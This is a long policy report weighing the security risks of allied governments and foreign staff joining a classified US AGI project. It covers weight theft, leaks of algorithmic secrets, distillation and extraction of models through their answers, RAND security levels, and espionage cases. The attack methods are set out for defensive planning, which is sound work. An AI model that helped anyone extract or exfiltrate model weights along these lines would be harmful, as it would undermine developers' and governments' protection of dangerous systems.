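# Security objections to foreign nationals and allied governments inside a classified AGI effort

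## What a classified AGI effort is and what allies might be given

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. In a classified AGI effort, the US government would run or closely direct a project to build such a system, and the work would be legally secret. As far as the public record shows, no such project exists. American companies build the leading models today, with staff from many countries. But advisers to Congress and outside writers have discussed a government project since at least 2024, and anyone planning one would soon have to decide what role allies would have. Other governments have researchers, chip factories and electricity that the project could use. In return, they would probably want some say over the project and some information about its work.

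Definitions of AGI differ. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses the term only for systems that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) uses it for systems that reach or begin to pass the upper limits of human ability in most cognitive fields, and that may speed up the development of still better AI. The possible speed-up matters most for security because, if AGI does accelerate AI research, a rival who steals an early version gets a tool for catching up as well as a product. How large the speed-up would be is an open question, and Zelikow and colleagues take no position on how near or how dangerous AGI is.

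### The secrets and the usual ways of guarding them

A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of data through a neural network and adjusting the numbers inside it until the outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. He thought a run of 10²⁹ operations was possible by 2030, in a data centre with tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. His projections assume that the trends of 2024 continue. If they are even roughly right, a government might want help with money and sites.

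Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training or getting anyone's permission. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so the developer may not notice for some time. Developers also have algorithmic secrets, which are ideas and training methods that let them reach a given capability with less computing power, some of which a person can memorize.

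Governments protect secrets largely by controlling who has access to them. A security clearance is a government's finding that it can trust a person with secrets up to a stated level; the US levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Investigators look into things like the applicant's finances and foreign contacts, and an agency then decides whether to grant the clearance. To see a particular secret, the holder must also need it for their job, a requirement called need-to-know. The most sensitive work is kept in compartments, which are separate bodies of information that officials admit people to one at a time. An engineer who runs an AGI project's cooling system might hold a Top Secret clearance and never see the training code. Letting an ally in therefore means making many smaller decisions about which people may enter which compartments.

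### How far Washington has moved

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. No such programme has been made public, but the government has since drawn closer to the AI companies.

The main document is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It gives officials 90 days to produce a plan for computing resources, including new AI facilities with high security requirements, and 120 days to form partnerships with willing AI companies. Under these partnerships the government may share threat intelligence, help vet personnel and strengthen the physical and cyber defences of data centres. The memorandum also has a classified annex. The public text does not classify any frontier model (a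 model among the most capable of its time) or offer allies a part in building American systems. Its only passage on allies tells the Secretary of State to work out how to share with them what US intelligence learns about threatening foreign AI.

In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, describes a government that depends on models and computing it does not own and could not replicate. This also limits what the government can keep secret, because US rules have long let officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. A company's model weights are ordinarily a trade secret, even if they are dangerous, and making them a state secret would take a contract or some stronger form of control.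 The government came closest to this in June 2026, when an export directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of the company's models, as reported in National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The White House has also had a task force since October, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day window for settling how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That window closes in mid-February 2027. The Force commissioned a report on AI risk and discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. It will not function as a research laboratory (Financial Express, 2026, *Who is Jay Clayton?*). Its dealings with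 the companies rest on a voluntary accord. On 3 December the six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

All this puts an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy and brings government security staff closer to the laboratories, but it is still a long way from a classified project. Anyone designing one, with or without allies, would start with companies that the government neither owns nor staffs.

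### What allies might supply, and three proposals

An ally here is a country that has a defence treaty with the United States or belongs to AUKUS, the US security pact with Britain and Australia. A partner state, such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, cooperates with the United States but has neither. Allies could take part by sending staff, hosting the computers, or sitting on a body that oversees the project. The published proposals combine these roles differently.

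Belfield wants the US government, its allies and leading Western companies to pool money and build the largest training clusters together. The allies he lists include Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. (Taiwan has no defence treaty with Washington, so this report counts it as a partner.) Britain and Canada would bring researchers; Canada, France and Scandinavia have electricity; and the Netherlands and East Asia together have most of the chip supply chain. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, which has three tiers of participating countries that differ in how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get access.

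Tiers are attractive for security because they make access a matter of degree. But the comparison with a fighter fails for model weights. Anyone who copies the weights file has the whole model, whereas a country that learns to make one part of an F-35 still has no aircraft.

Forethought, a research organisation, goes further on hosting and oversight with its proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international body that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to do the development. Washington would hold 52 per cent of the votes and could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of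 the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. Half the data centres would be outside the United States. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and its leaders would have access to kill switches.

The note's author calls it a work in progress and expects the specifics to be wrong. A security reviewer would still balk at the proposal to encourage China to join as a non-founding member. The scheme leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that more likely.

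Zelikow and colleagues propose only a coalition for defence, whose members would assess what hostile states or uncontrolled AI systems might do and prepare countermeasures. Its small inner circle would admit countries that are "ready, willing, and able", with chip suppliers and national AI safety institutes in wider circles around it. They see a start in the cooperation between the British and American safety institutes, which had begun testing companies' models before release. A coalition like this could do much of its work without hosting any training runs. It would still face the secrecy problem, because Zelikow and colleagues expect some of the work to need classified data, and perhaps models that developers have fine-tuned on it.

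### The objection, and who makes it

People can oppose allied participation without thinking badly of allies. A stolen copy of the model weights works as well as the original, and nobody can recall it. Each person, building and government with access adds some chance of a theft, and the project has to prevent every theft. Foreigners add more risk than Americans because US investigators can learn less about someone's life abroad, and US courts have less hold over someone who can go home. Opponents conclude that the project should exclude allies and pay the extra cost, since money can replace most of what allies offer but can't undo a theft.

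The premise about money is the weakest. Belfield points out that Taiwan's TSMC plans to keep its most advanced chip production in Taiwan, and that it is unclear how far US subsidies will change this. But the United States already buys those chips without showing anyone its models, so its need for them is a reason to give allies access only if the allies are prepared to withhold the chips.

US officials mostly make a narrower objection, about individuals and especially Chinese nationals. Several in the Trump administration have called employing Chinese nationals at AI companies a national security vulnerability, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. The companies worry about spies too. OpenAI's security training includes the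 story of a stranger with a child at a San Francisco playground who makes small talk with an employee about work and turns out to be a spy. In November, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies were recruiting from the intelligence services.

The case that officials cite most involves a partner state's citizen. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi employee of OpenAI, for allegedly planting an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Clayton brought it up the next week as evidence of "the lengths that people will go to", but Asianet Newsable noted that he did not call it state-sponsored. Alfozan's lawyer says the allegations are out of character and points out that prosecutors charged him under a recording statute, not with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. If the allegation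 is true, the case shows how easily an insider might plant a device, but it is not yet evidence of what friendly governments do.

Some of the clearest statements that allied *governments* would weaken security come from people who want to include them. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but second to the national project on security. Forethought lists harder information security as one drawback of an international project compared with a purely American one. Neither estimates how large the security difference would be. Belfield's ranks are his own judgments, and they don't show whether the allied project would be slightly riskier than the national one or ten times as risky.

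The answer also depends on what an allied project is compared with. Belfield ranks private companies last on security, and Forethought thinks more government involvement could improve on their security. If both are right, an allied project would be less secure than a well-run national one but more secure than what exists today.

### Four dangers, in one example

Suppose a classified AGI project has 2,000 staff and will run for three years. An ally offers 200 staff and a site for training, and asks for 20 oversight seats. People who object to such an offer on "security grounds" may mean any of four things.

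- **The ally itself spies.** Its intelligence service asks some of the 200 to bring home training methods, or puts equipment in the data centre. Vetting by the ally is useless here. These people are loyal to their government, and that is the problem.
- **An adversary recruits inside the ally.** A Chinese or Russian service pays or blackmails one of the 200, or an aide to one of the 20 overseers. The ally's government is a victim too and wants to catch the spy, so the quality of its vetting and counterintelligence matters a great deal.
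- **The ally passes secrets on.** The government receives information properly and then gives it to a domestic company, or to a third country whose goodwill it needs. There may be no infiltrator to find. What restrains the ally is the agreement it signed and its interest in keeping it.
- **The ally uses its position as leverage.** Halfway through the project it threatens to close the site or call its staff home unless it gets earlier access to the model. No secret has leaked at all.

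The parties disagree more about leverage than about the other dangers, because some people want allies to have it. Forethought includes the kill switches so that other members can stop the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists, but a US security officer would list them as a vulnerability.

Treating the dangers as one leads to the wrong remedies. Stricter background checks might catch a recruited spy but would not help against a government that threatens to cut the power. The same incident can also fit several of the dangers. A recorder behind a television looks the same whether the person who planted it works for his own government, another government, or himself.

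### The steps of the review

A decision-maker with this offer on the desk would have to work through roughly these questions:

1. What does the project have to keep secret, and from whom?
2. Would this particular government spy on it?
3. How much does the chance of a leak grow with each person who has access?
4. Should nationality decide who may work on the project?
5. Can the project rely on the ally's clearances and secrecy laws?
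6. Can managers divide the work so that the 200 see only their own part?
7. What would export law have to permit?
8. Should access depend on the ally's ties with China?
9. Is the ally's site safe enough to train a model there?
10. Can the 20 overseers do their job without the model weights?
11. What would the project lose by refusing?

The other questions depend on the first, because a site that is too risky for the weights may be suitable for work that doesn't need to be secret. The project could also accept only part of the offer. For example, it could turn down the site, admit 50 of the 200 staff to a few compartments, and grant the oversight seats on condition that the people who hold them never have access to the weights.

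## Deciding what has to stay secret

The project's security staff couldn't guard everything equally well, so the decision-maker has to decide what matters most. It helps to sort the secrets by how they could get out, because a safeguard that stops one kind of loss may not stop another. Most of the secrets fall into four groups: model weights, code and data, algorithmic secrets, and the project's plans.

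### Four kinds of secret and how they leave

Model weights are bulky. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) puts the largest files in the range of terabytes. A model with a trillion numbers in it, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. Over a line that carries 1 gigabit per second, a thief with free access to the file would need

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 16,000 seconds,

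or about 4.4 hours. Now suppose the project caps all traffic leaving the data centre at 1 megabyte per second. The same transfer takes two million seconds, about 23 days, which gives the guards three weeks to notice it if they are looking. A thief could cut this down. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the model somewhat worse but shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, and the copy would then be out in under six days. Someone who carries out a disk drive avoids the cap altogether.

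The cap does almost nothing to protect code. A custom training system can take tens of thousands of lines, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026). Fifty thousand lines of 40 characters come to 2 megabytes, which would take two seconds to send out under the cap. Raw training data can be as large as the weights, but the instructions for choosing and cleaning it are short.

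Algorithmic secrets are often smaller still. One example, before its inventors published it, was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. A researcher could explain that idea over lunch, and limits on network traffic don't stop people from sharing what they remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who said that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The study found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend.

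Size matters, but an idea is also harder to protect if many people need it for their work, if it sits in many documents and machines, or if outsiders can infer it from how the model behaves. Some ideas are worth stealing for only a few weeks, because someone else will soon have them.

The plans include the schedule, the sites, the test results and the project's own estimate of how close it is to AGI. They are also short enough that anyone at the right meeting can repeat them. Most go out of date, but the news that a method works may be more valuable than it looks, because rivals can use it to decide where to spend their effort. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes this effect. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers followed within months, some using several times less training compute. A company has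 to reveal such news when it sells the product, whereas a classified project could keep it secret for longer. However, an ally's overseers would be among the first outsiders to hear it.

### The Google case

The best-documented theft from an AI developer involved files about its computing systems. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national with permanent residence in the United States, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account, and continued for about a year. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Meanwhile he was discussing a senior job with one Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded another. Counts of the files he took range from more than 500, in Mint's *500 secret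 AI files and a China startup*, to more than 1,000, which prosecutors alleged in a 2025 indictment.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* (2026) reported. People still cite this verdict as the first American conviction for AI-related economic espionage, but in August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

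So the case is weak evidence about what foreign governments do, but better evidence about how little skill a theft needs. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge found the scheme "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The uploads still went on for about a year. Ding's lawyers argued that a large number of Google employees and contractors could see many of the documents. The jury wasn't persuaded, but a security officer should be worried if the lawyers were right.

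Ding also told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. Founders exaggerate, but if the claim was even partly true, he was selling his own experience along with the files, and software that monitors uploads can't detect that.

### Losing a model through its answers

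A rival can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models.

Distillation requires relatively little text. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into smaller ones. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 16 gigabytes. Under the 1-megabyte-per-second cap, a usable set of answers of that size could be sent out in 4.4 hours, compared with 23 days for the weights.

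A distilled copy is worse than the original, and smaller copies are worse still. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 per cent. Distilled models may also do well on the tests they were tuned for and badly on other tasks. To get good reasoning, the rival would probably still need to do its own large-scale training by trial and error. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs several-fold, though probably less than tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a developer who wants only one narrow skill.

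Researchers have also used more direct attacks, recovering parts of an OpenAI model just by querying it. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 work on securing weights, told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to ensure that an online model's weights can't be extracted.

Letting allies use the model without holding a copy is a reasonable compromise if the project limits the number of questions. Suppose each of the 20 overseers asks 100 questions a day and gets 1,000-token answers. Together they would collect 2 million tokens a day and need about five and a half years to reach 4 billion tokens, longer than the project is due to run. If the ally connects its own software to the model with no quota, it could collect that many quickly. A sudden rise in automated queries, or a long series of questions that covers one subject systematically, would be a warning sign.

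### Is a training method harder to protect than a bomb design?

An AGI project would probably be harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project, to which advocates of a secret project often compare it. A bomb design is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but the computers needed to run a new training method can be bought. Many people also already know the methods. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that thousands of people across the laboratories had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks.

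The law also protects AI secrets less than nuclear ones. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone produces it, unless the government releases it. No comparable law covers AI, so a company's training methods and weights begin as trade secrets. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) proposes a new classification system that would make the most dangerous models and the methods for building them state secrets.

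Nuclear history also offers evidence against the importance of keeping designs secret. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment, which asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public literature. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. This suggests that secrecy about the design was probably never the main thing that kept bombs scarce. The difficulty of getting plutonium or enriched uranium mattered more.

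Copying the bomb was slow even for countries that knew a great deal. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain didn't test a bomb until 1952. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that bomb-building depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't fully write down. AI development also seems to depend partly on such knowledge. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, use much more of their compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they still need trial and error, whatever they have learned from American developers.

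Chips might then be the limiting input, as plutonium was. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to use it. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

I think chips are only partly comparable to plutonium, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Someone who steals several years of these improvements needs far fewer chips, while someone who steals a good bomb design still has to obtain the plutonium. China also already has chips, though fewer than it wants.

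Algorithmic secrets are therefore probably harder to keep than bomb designs were, but whether losing them does more harm depends on who gets them. A terrorist group could do little with a method for training frontier models, while a well-funded Chinese laboratory could use it in its next training run. The need for tacit knowledge is less reassuring than usual with allies, because the 200 staff would acquire that knowledge by working on the project and take it home.

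### Which secrets need protection first

Aschenbrenner argues that algorithmic secrets need AGI-level security years before the weights do, because researchers work out the methods for building an AGI well before training produces its weights. In 2024 he thought that stealing GPT-4's weights would do China little good without the methods used to produce them, but that the methods then under development might be worth as much to China as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger.

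The reasoning about order seems right. If the example project trains its most capable model in the third year, its methods will have been exposed for two years by then. Staff who join at the start would see some of the most valuable ideas while the weights were still unremarkable. But the June 2026 export directive on Anthropic's models suggests that weights have become sensitive sooner than in his example. And a project can't wait until its weights are sensitive to start securing them, because secure data centres take years to build.

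Aschenbrenner also forecast that, without much better security, American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. An outsider judging that forecast would want to know how quickly rivals catch up. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index of capability.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. Under a stricter test, in which the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, but the two groups aren't the same. Epoch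 compared Chinese and American models separately and found that the Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023.

Both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

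A project can use the lag to estimate how long an American lead has lasted once a company releases a product. The lag doesn't show how the others caught up. They may have stolen secrets, but they also do their own research, hire each other's staff, hear gossip, rebuild methods from public clues and distil released models. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. We would therefore expect a short lag even if nobody stole anything. A long lag wouldn't prove that the secrets were safe, since a thief might lack the chips to use them or might keep the resulting model hidden.

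*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) says that every leading American laboratory is "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party, and cites insiders who said that state actors were regularly stealing model weights. This may be true, but the insiders are anonymous, and the claim supports the report's case for stronger security and closer government involvement. If China did have the latest American weights, it would be a little odd for its companies to keep releasing models that are months behind.

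A project could look for better evidence of leaks internally, for example with a canary trap, in which security staff give each group a slightly different false detail and wait to see which version turns up outside. That can show where a leak began, which comparing benchmark scores cannot.

### RAND's security levels

The usual vocabulary for how much protection a secret needs comes from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. They defined five security levels by the kind of attacker that each should stop:

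| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but more access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
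| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The security levels are based on expert judgment, and their wording is more cautious at the top. An SL4 system can "likely" stop most attacks of the kind it is meant to resist, while SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system can stop most attacks at that level.

Others have since tried to turn SL5 into something engineers can build. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national programme. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a task force of more than 50 participants from AI companies, government and the chip industry. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives its own estimate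 that frontier developers are at roughly SL3, well short of SL5.

RAND's 2026 study adds a parallel set of five security levels for algorithmic secrets. It lists 44 routes of attack, 38 of which carry over from the work on weights. The six new ones include coaxing secrets out of staff in conversation, recruiting former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about human spying. At the top level, researchers would work only in approved, isolated rooms, and nobody would belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Staff would also face travel restrictions and might have to live on site.

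In the 2026 study, experts from ordinary cybersecurity backgrounds questioned whether measures like soundproofing and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential. Aschenbrenner thinks the slowdown from security is clearly acceptable, because America would do better to keep 90 per cent of its pace than to have rivals steal everything at once. That is a good argument if the alternative is losing everything, but a 10 per cent slowdown is harder to justify if rivals currently get only part of what the laboratories know, and get it late.

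The strictest rules are much less of a burden if they cover only a few secrets, which may be possible. Nevo says that most work in a laboratory doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's full weights. Aschenbrenner guesses that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the key implementation details of any one breakthrough, though more need the general idea. A project can also protect different secrets at different security levels, such as SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its methods.

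The 200 staff from the ally don't fit neatly into the table. A disgruntled employee is an SL3 problem, but an employee placed or recruited by a foreign intelligence service has the backing of a state. RAND's 2026 study acknowledges that such people are hard to detect, and relies mainly on compartments to limit what any one of them can learn.

### What each part of the offer would reveal

None of the ally's proposed roles requires it to have a readable copy of the weights. They differ a good deal in what else the ally would need to see. From least to most:

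| Role | What the ally needs to see | What it might reach anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Hosting the training site | Building plans, power and cooling needs, part of the schedule | The weights, if the project trains the model there |
| 2. Holding the 20 oversight seats | Plans, test results, a limited number of the model's answers | Methods that come up in briefings; a partial copy, if nobody limits queries |
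| 3. Supplying engineers, data staff or testers | Code and data for their own part of the work | Other code, if access controls are loose |
| 4. Supplying researchers | Algorithmic secrets and code in their own compartment | Ideas from other compartments, through conversation |

Ranking the roles by what the ally could reach would change the order. The host needs to know very little but has the machines on its soil, so hosting is the most dangerous role if the project mainly fears losing the weights. The researchers would be the bigger risk, starting in their first week, if the project is more worried about its methods.

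## Judging whether a friendly government will spy

An ally's access is more dangerous if its government means to steal from the project. Treaties don't rule this out, since the United States and friendly governments have spied on each other for decades. In 2014, for example, German police arrested an employee of their country's foreign intelligence service who had sold more than 200 documents to the CIA. The decision-maker therefore has to judge how likely the ally is to spy and what it would want.

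### Five insiders

The best-known American cases involve US citizens who passed secrets to friendly recipients.

| Insider and recipient | Position | Material | Duration | How it came out | Sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jonathan Pollard, Israel | Civilian analyst in US Navy intelligence | More than 1,000 classified documents, many on Arab and Soviet weapons | 1984–85 | A colleague reported that he was taking documents out of the office | Life; paroled in 2015 |
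| Robert Kim, South Korea | Civilian computer specialist, Office of Naval Intelligence | Dozens of classified documents, many on Asian militaries | Several months in 1996 | FBI surveillance, including a camera in his office | 9 years |
| Steven Lalas, Greece | Soldier, later a State Department communications officer | An estimated 700 documents, some on US policy in the Balkans | 1977–93 | A Greek official revealed knowledge of a secret US cable | 14 years |
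| Leandro Aragoncillo, politicians in the Philippines | Marine in the vice-president's office, later an FBI analyst | Classified reports on Philippine politics | 2000–05 | He intervened in an associate's immigration case, and the FBI then checked his computer use | 10 years |
| Ben-Ami Kadish, Israel | Mechanical engineer at a US Army arsenal | 50 to 100 documents, some on nuclear weapons, the F-15 and the Patriot missile | 1979–85 | Not publicly explained; prosecutors charged him in 2008 | $50,000 fine, no prison |

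Aragoncillo's case differs from the others because his recipients included opposition figures who wanted to remove President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo. The Philippine government was closer to being the target of his spying than the customer for it. Allies have factions, so in the example project, one of the 20 overseers might pass a secret to a party leader and it might never reach the ally's intelligence service.

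The Israeli cases are the best evidence of how a friendly service chooses its targets. In its 1987 damage assessment, partly declassified since, the CIA found that Pollard's handlers mainly wanted intelligence on Arab states, Pakistan's nuclear programme and Soviet weapons, and showed no interest in America's own military plans. Kadish, however, gave the same Israeli handler documents about American weapons. The FBI arrested Pollard in 1985, but prosecutors did not charge Kadish until more than 20 years later, and the judge who sentenced him said the delay was a mystery.

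Kim said he gave South Korea information that an ally should have had. Pollard made a similar argument about Israel, but his handlers also paid him a monthly salary. Lalas received about $24,000 in his last two years of spying. Kadish apparently got little more than small gifts and dinners. A project that looked only for unexplained money might have caught Pollard or Lalas, but probably not Kim or Kadish.

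Israel took no part in the case of Stewart Nozette, though he often appears on lists of people who spied for it. Nozette was an American space scientist who had held high-level clearances. In 2009 an FBI agent contacted him, posing as an officer of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Nozette took cash and handed over classified information about US satellites. He pleaded guilty to attempted espionage, and in 2012 a judge sentenced him to 13 years. The indictment didn't accuse Israel of anything. His case shows that a scientist with access may be willing to sell secrets to a friendly government, but it isn't evidence that a friendly government was buying them.

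### Stealing technology for industry

An ally that spied on an AGI project would probably be after technology, so economic espionage is a closer comparison than most of these cases. The best-known examples are French. In 1990 the magazine *L'Express* reported that French intelligence had recruited employees of IBM and Texas Instruments and passed what they learned to Bull, a state-owned French computer maker. Pierre Marion, who ran French foreign intelligence in the early 1980s, said on American television in 1991 that France and the United States were political allies but competitors in business and technology, and that he had set up a unit to collect such secrets.

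In 1993, American newspapers obtained what appeared to be a French government list of dozens of US companies to spy on. Hughes Aircraft withdrew from that year's Paris Air Show, but France remained a US ally throughout.

Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), described economic espionage by five friendly countries, which it labeled A to E, in its testimony *Economic Espionage: Information on Threat From U.S. Allies* (1996). Country B's intelligence service had recruited people in the European offices of three American computer and electronics firms, apparently to help a struggling national company, which fits the reports about France. US intelligence considered Country A the most aggressive of the allies that spied on the United States. The GAO mostly relayed what intelligence and security agencies told it, so its testimony is good evidence of what those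 agencies believed but weaker evidence of how much the allies took.

The French cases are also relevant to hosting. The recruits worked for American firms in Europe, where the local service could approach them on its own territory. An American company that sent a few dozen engineers to run the ally's training site would face the same problem.

A more recent case shows how little the public may learn about an ally. In January 2025 the US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, added South Korea to its list of sensitive countries. The public found out in March, and the listing took effect on 15 April. South Korea went into the lowest category of the list, which has also included Israel, Taiwan and India. The department reviews visits and joint work with a listed country more closely before they go ahead, but listing doesn't end cooperation.

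South Korea's foreign ministry said the reason for the listing was security at the laboratories, not US foreign policy. Reporters connected the listing with an incident the department's inspector general described to Congress in 2024. Idaho National Laboratory had fired a contractor's employee who tried to board a flight to South Korea with the laboratory's export-controlled reactor design software. The employee's emails and chats showed that the person knew about the export restriction and had been in contact with a foreign government.

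The inspector general didn't name that government, and the department didn't say publicly that the incident had caused the listing. Some observers thought that talk in Seoul of building nuclear weapons was a more likely reason. The incident is suspicious, but it doesn't establish that South Korea's government tried to steal the software. South Korea soon asked to be removed from the list. Since the department had added the country without announcing it, a reviewer should get the current list from the department rather than rely on press reports.

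South Korea is on Belfield's list of coalition members and among Forethought's nine founders. If it were the ally offering staff, the Energy Department's approach would give the project a middle option of accepting them but reviewing each person's access more closely.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Most of the older cases ended in a conviction, but the case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the former OpenAI engineer, hasn't reached trial. He is charged only with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Alfozan, a US permanent resident, has pleaded not guilty. Saudi Arabia is a partner state rather than a treaty ally, so even a proven Saudi operation would be only weak evidence about how treaty allies behave.

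The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the complaint. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found the recorder, hidden in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of the conference room's television. It had been installed about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there, which often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

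ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes an October memo in which prosecutors cited Alfozan's Saudi contacts to argue for his detention. They alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had messaged him often during 2025 and 2026 and repeatedly tried to recruit him for a Saudi AI initiative. Alfozan allegedly replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested. He had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, at the start of his parental leave, but the FBI arrested him on 9 October. According to the memo, a Saudi military official then paid for his family's flight out.

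Earlier filings also described searches inside OpenAI, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report that relays the Financial Times. Prosecutors say Alfozan repeatedly asked OpenAI's Codex tool about the company's meetings with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, and with the Saudi communications ministry. They also say he was in touch with the minister.

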